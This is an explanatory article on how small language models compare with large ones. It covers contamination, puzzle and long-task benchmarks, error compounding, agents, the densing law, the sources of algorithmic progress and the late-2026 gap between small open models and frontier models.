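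VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, which is in effect an altered-question test because its makers modified the Olympiad problems in it. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the changes lowered the overall scores of three leading models by 1.9 to 3.5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% on the modified problems. Remembering the original problems can't by itself explain VibeThinker-3B's higher score. But the modified problems had been public for about seven months when Weibo released the model, so they could have been in its training data.

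### Unfamiliar puzzles and other languages

A logic puzzle unlike anything in the training data is a stronger test than an altered contest problem. DeepSeek's distilled models suit this test because they all trained on the same samples. *CogniLoad* (2025) generates logic puzzles of adjustable length and reports the following scores, shown beside DeepSeek's own figures for MATH-500.

| DeepSeek-R1 student | MATH-500 | Puzzles of length 20 | Length 50 | Length 100 | Length 250 |
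|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 19 | 16 | 15 | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 92.8 | 37 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.3 | 78 | 55 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 94.5 | 89 | 66 | 48 | 27 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores within 2 points of the 70-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 but solves fewer than half as many of the shortest puzzles. The larger model's odds of a right answer are 1.3 times the smaller model's on MATH-500, 1.9 times on AIME 2024 and about 14 times on the shortest puzzles. Each model answered 3,500 puzzles at each length, so chance can't explain the gap on the shortest ones.

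This is the clearest sign that models with similar mathematics scores can differ widely in general reasoning. Size may not be the whole cause, though. The two smallest students began as specialized mathematics models and the others as general ones, so the small ones may have been worse at puzzles before DeepSeek trained them. Larger models also have almost no advantage on the longest puzzles, where even the 70-billion-parameter model usually fails.

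Specialized training can make a model worse at unfamiliar work. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on writing logical constraints in a formal language. Every distilled Qwen model scored lower than Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 50.8% and the ordinary one 69.9%. DeepSeek's training samples were mostly mathematics and ordinary code, so they included little that would help with this task. But narrow training doesn't always have this effect. Phi-4-reasoning improved even on planning puzzles that its developers had not targeted.

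Small and large models can also fail in different ways. *SLR* (2025) tests whether models can infer a general rule from examples. Llama 3.2 1B tended to copy details from the examples instead of stating a rule. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model attempted complex reasoning but often went wrong partway through. Success fell from 96% among the shortest tenth of answers to zero among the longest, although harder puzzles probably also required longer answers.

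Results are less consistent when the language changes. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tests altered grade-school math problems in Bangla. Scores dropped least for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, while Qwen3-32B did poorly until the researchers asked it to reason step by step, which raised its score by an average of 24 points. The same instruction lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Every model had trouble when the alteration added an operation or mixed whole numbers, decimals and fractions. A model that leads in one language may not lead in others, as phi-4's weaker multilingual results had shown.

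### How small errors grow over many steps

Suppose a company wants to copy the details of 50 invoices into a spreadsheet. A small model gets 98% of invoices right and a large one 99%, so their scores on a benchmark of single invoices would differ by only one percentage point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. The small model would therefore get all 50 invoices right 36% of the time, and the large one 61%.

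The same rule gives the number of steps, H, after which the chance of a perfect record falls to one-half:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps without error | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls to one-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 35 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaling can have growing practical benefits even when benchmark scores barely rise. By its formula, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the model can handle, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten.

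They tested the idea with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without reasoning traces. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models in each family stayed accurate for significantly more turns. Having a model answer several times and combining the answers did not reproduce the benefit of size.

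Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, that implies an accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy, so the models were getting worse as they went. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors, which affected even models with over 200 billion parameters.

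Training models to write reasoning traces fixed this second problem. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of errors as with a clean one. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six additions at once, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, did over 100. Among models that reasoned, larger ones still completed longer tasks.

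Part of that advantage may come from noticing mistakes, an ability the formula ignores. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested how well models' answers held up when errors were put into their chains of reasoning. With arithmetic errors, robustness was about 0.42 for the smallest models and 0.8 to 0.9 for those with over 500 billion parameters, rising by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in size. With redundant steps, small models did as well as large ones. Larger models may also have been trained better, and a trend across sizes can't fully separate that effect from the effect of size.

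Other failures on long problems affect models of all sizes. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated contest problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it came after others.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) breaks hard mathematics problems into intermediate questions called milestones. For every model, the most common failure was to pass the test on the milestones but not solve the full problem, even when given a plan and the milestone answers. This happened in 33% to 48% of the problem groups. Failing both the milestones and the full problem, regardless of help, was rarer for gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen models (6% to 9%) than for Llama 3.3 70B (16%) or the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 (13%). Newer small models evidently had more of the component skills than some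 older large ones, but models of every size had trouble combining them.

### Small models in agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of actions, such as searching a database or editing a file. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, argues that large models are not essential for this, despite the risk of compounding errors. It points out that agents usually send every request to one large general-purpose model, even though most requests are fairly simple, and outlines how developers could move the simple ones to small models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and reserving large ones for the hardest cases, such as reasoning that links many facts, safety-critical judgments and combining information from long documents.

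In the invoice example, suppose a program compares each entry with the invoice total and catches 90% of the small model's mistakes, and the model tries again whenever the program finds one. The share of invoices that end up wrong falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the chance of completing all 50 correctly rises from 36% to 90%, compared with 61% for the large model without the program. The large model would reach about 95% with the program, but the remaining difference might not be worth the large model's cost. Where errors are hard to detect, as in judging whether a contract clause is risky, the small model's mistakes can't be corrected this way.

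*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) supports part of this argument. It compared open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on their own, as single agents with tools, and in systems of several agents. Step-by-step reasoning and tools substantially improved the results, while using multiple agents added overhead but little further benefit. Tools can therefore make up for some of a small model's weaknesses, but whether they narrow the gap with larger models depends on how much those models gain from the same tools.

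Comparisons within model families suggest that the benefit of size depends heavily on the task. On Meta's tool-use test, Llama 3.2 3B matched the 8B model while the 1B fell far behind, so calling a tool correctly seems to require a few billion parameters, and doubling them adds little. But on long documents, gpt-oss-120b led gpt-oss-20b by 20 points. Newer training can outweigh size here too, since even Qwen3.5-4B beat gpt-oss-120b.

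In programming, the smaller gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 models trailed the larger ones by 8 to 10 points on LiveCodeBench, but those problems are self-contained. Changing a real piece of software also involves finding the right files, making edits that fit together and running tests. These extra steps create more chances to make mistakes but also to catch them, since a failed test shows that something is broken. A small model could handle much of this work if it could use such signals to recover, or recognize when to pass the task to a larger model. Passing on only some tasks would reduce how often the large model runs, but would still require having one.

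## How fast the size needed for a given score is falling

A single small model may beat a large one because it had an unusually good teacher model or because the test questions happened to suit it. A steady trend across many developers' models is harder to explain away. It also supports the bolder argument that, if the size needed for a given score keeps shrinking, today's largest models will soon look as oversized as GPT-3 does now, and that perhaps nobody needed to build them.

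### The densing law

The best-known measurement of this trend comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is the model's number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. If the reference model needs 6 billion parameters to match a model with 2 billion, the smaller model has a density of 3.

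To estimate N̂, the team trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters. Most of these scored no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so the team measured their loss in predicting the correct answers and reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. It used these results to fit a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training text. It then used larger published models to fit a second curve, which predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Working backward from a score through both curves gives the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that score.

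Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. The highest density reached by each date followed

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B,

with A about 0.007 when t is in days. Density therefore doubled every ln(2)/0.007, or 99, days, which is 3.3 months. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. It puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

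The team's example compares MiniCPM-2.4B with Mistral 7B, which was released on September 27, 2023. MiniCPM-2.4B came out 127 days later and did at least as well with about 35% of the parameters. The formula gives e^(−0.007 × 127), or 41%, as the share needed. The team behind the law also makes the MiniCPM models, so the example is not neutral.

Researchers at Tsinghua University also cite falling prices. A million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 at the end of 2022 and about 7.5 cents by August 2024, a 266-fold fall. The law predicts only a 52-fold fall in size over those 20 months, so other causes, such as better hardware and competition, probably contributed.

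### What could inflate the trend

A model's density rises when it is trained on more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling law, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as one with about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the equivalent is about 23 billion parameters. The smaller model would therefore have a density of 3 to 10 without any improvement in methods, because it was trained on 15 times as much text.

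Contamination can also raise density, and a small change in score can mean a large change in effective size. On MMLU-Pro, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores less than 4 points higher than the 9-billion-parameter one. Four points of inflation could make the smaller model look three times as dense, which is over five months of progress at the reported rate. Contamination has probably grown, because four of the five benchmarks date from 2020 or 2021 and more copies and paraphrases of their questions have likely entered training data since then. This growth matters because constant contamination would raise every model's density without affecting the doubling time. The law also tracks only the densest model at each date, so the most inflated scores have the most influence.

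The effect of distillation is less clear. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by pruning or distilling a larger model usually had a lower density than the original, so simple compression doesn't seem to drive the trend. But a larger model can also serve as a teacher during pre-training, as with the small Gemma 2 models, or generate training text, as GPT-4o did for phi-4. The formula includes only the finished model's parameters, so the teacher's contribution looks like the student's own efficiency.

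A ranking of very small models suggests that progress has recently been slower than the law predicts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* places Qwen3 4B 2507, from mid-2025, fourth among models with up to 4 billion parameters. One of the three models ahead of it is MiniCPM5-2B, from September 2026. According to the law, the size needed to match the Qwen model should have halved four times in the roughly 14 months between the two releases, to 250 million parameters, but the smallest of the three models ahead of it has 1.7 billion. This check is rough because the ranking uses different tests from the law's, and developers may not have put much effort into models as small as 250 million parameters.

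The trend seems not to apply to factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points to accuracy. If the size needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xiao and colleagues measured mostly reasoning, programming and academic knowledge, so this result is better described as a limit on the densing law's scope than as the falsification the paper claims.

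### The delay before leading performance runs on a gaming card

A gaming graphics card has too little memory for the largest models, so the best model that fits on one shows how fast smaller models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that a single top-end card costing less than $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an index that combines many tests, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, but it scored 4 points lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond.

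Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be somewhat longer in real use. Many of the leading small models also have around 30 billion parameters, so the delay is probably longer still for models with fewer than 10 billion.

The data behind that estimate end in August 2025, but a later result suggests a similar delay. In April 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B without reasoning traces matched scores that leading reasoning models had reached less than a year earlier.

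In its latest update, Epoch AI finds that the best open models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is weak evidence about small models, because the best open models can be very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which ranked first among open models at its release in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

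### Where the efficiency gains come from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so the training compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. They considered whether new methods might help more at larger scales, but judged the effect negligible.

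Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced individual components with older ones. Most of the newer components had cut the compute needed by less than half. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts brought the total gain to about 76 times, still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

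The team then trained both designs at a range of scales and found that the gap between them grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' contributes another factor of 3.7. This gain, too, appears mainly at large scale, because the two recommendations are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested.

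Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide up the total on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, all the progress together might amount to a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

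These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the study's LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. The study also has no experiments on training data and does not cover post-training. Epoch AI adds that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that help only at large scale.

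Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly by combining model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han caution that design work did more than save compute, since much of it stopped very large training runs from failing. They also expect careful selection of text to help small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

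Millidge argues more broadly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that even the recent success of reinforcement learning was partly a data breakthrough, because it depended on better pre-trained models.

### From "less each year" to "never needed"

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the compute needed for a given score has fallen faster than it would have if training runs had stayed small. A method that helps mainly in large runs may look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers restricted to small runs might have been slow to recognize its value.

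Gundlach and colleagues measure scale by training compute, so a model with few parameters can still benefit fully from methods that work best at scale if it is trained on enough text. Qwen3-8B, for example, took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train, over 100 times the amount at which they calculate their 3,360-fold gain.

Their result also doesn't explain much of the densing law. The largest gain they found came from adopting Transformers, which were already standard by 2023, when the densing law's data begin. The fall in size since then must come mostly from better data, longer training, teacher models and other changes. Of these, better data depends least on large training runs, since Patel and Han found a large benefit even in small ones. But people have often used large models to prepare data, as the phi-1 team did when it had GPT-4 rate code samples.

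It is also possible that researchers found methods suited to large scale because that was where they were looking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and illustrates scale-dependent progress with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In a world with scarce compute, researchers would have had good reason to look for a different kind of algorithm, one that gets more out of small training runs. Nobody knows how well they would have done. The history of the field shows that the known route to today's small models went through large ones, which is weaker than showing that no other route exists.

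### Hooker's case against size

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the field has relied on scale for too long. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. In a 2025 essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, she argues that it isn't and that the link between compute and performance is becoming less predictable.

According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), Hooker's main evidence is two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Small models increasingly outscored much larger predecessors. For example, Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that their predictions for actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

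According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of Hooker's essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, much of the recent progress came from techniques that need little extra training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and looking up documents. Hooker expects future gains to come from compute used when a model answers, synthetic data designed for a purpose and better ways for people to work with models.

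The leaderboard evidence shows that size is a poor guide when comparing models from different years. It doesn't show that size has stopped helping, because each of these pairs compares a newer small model with an older large one. Within a single generation, such as Qwen3.5, larger models still generally score higher. Size also still predicts factual recall well. Across the 100 models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, parameter count alone accounted for about 82% of the variation in accuracy.

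Defenders of scaling can accept most of Hooker's examples, since Gwern had argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that large models come first and efficient small ones follow. Distillation, one of Hooker's examples, takes little compute only once someone has trained the teacher model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% as much training compute, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute. Gundlach and colleagues reply more fundamentally that ingenuity and scale are hard to separate if the best ideas help mainly in large training runs. Hooker's argument about the scaling laws is stronger, since a low loss doesn't guarantee a high score on any particular task.

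In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) makes a more modest case for small models. Raffel accepts that larger models may keep improving but doubts that the improvement will always justify exponentially growing costs. Similarly, airliners stopped getting faster in the 1960s because supersonic flight was possible but too expensive for what it offered. Raffel suspects that a model good enough for most purposes could be much smaller than today's leading models. That could be true even if the hardest tasks always require the largest models.

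### The gap in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models by its Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability based on many tests. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored 263, the highest in the ranking for a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 254 with over four times as many parameters. The top model in the ranking, with 33 billion parameters, scored 306.

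That ranking stops at 40 billion parameters. The company's Intelligence Index also covers the leading models, and the table shows its scores from September 2026. The scores for the two smallest models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The others come from the company's announcement of a slightly revised version of the index, so the comparison between the two groups is approximate.

| Model | Parameters | Index version | Score |
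|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 4.2 | 15 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | about 8 billion | 4.2 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 2.4 trillion | 4.3 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 4.3 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 4.3 | 53 |

The revision changed only two of the tests, so it is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between Ling 3.0 Tiny and the leaders. MiniCPM5-2B scored within a point of a model three times its size.

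Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose how large their leading models are, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap comes from size and how much from better data, longer training or more compute when answering. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the sizes of closed models from how many facts they know. These estimates aren't independent evidence that size explains the gap, because they assume that closed models follow the same relationship between size and knowledge as open ones.
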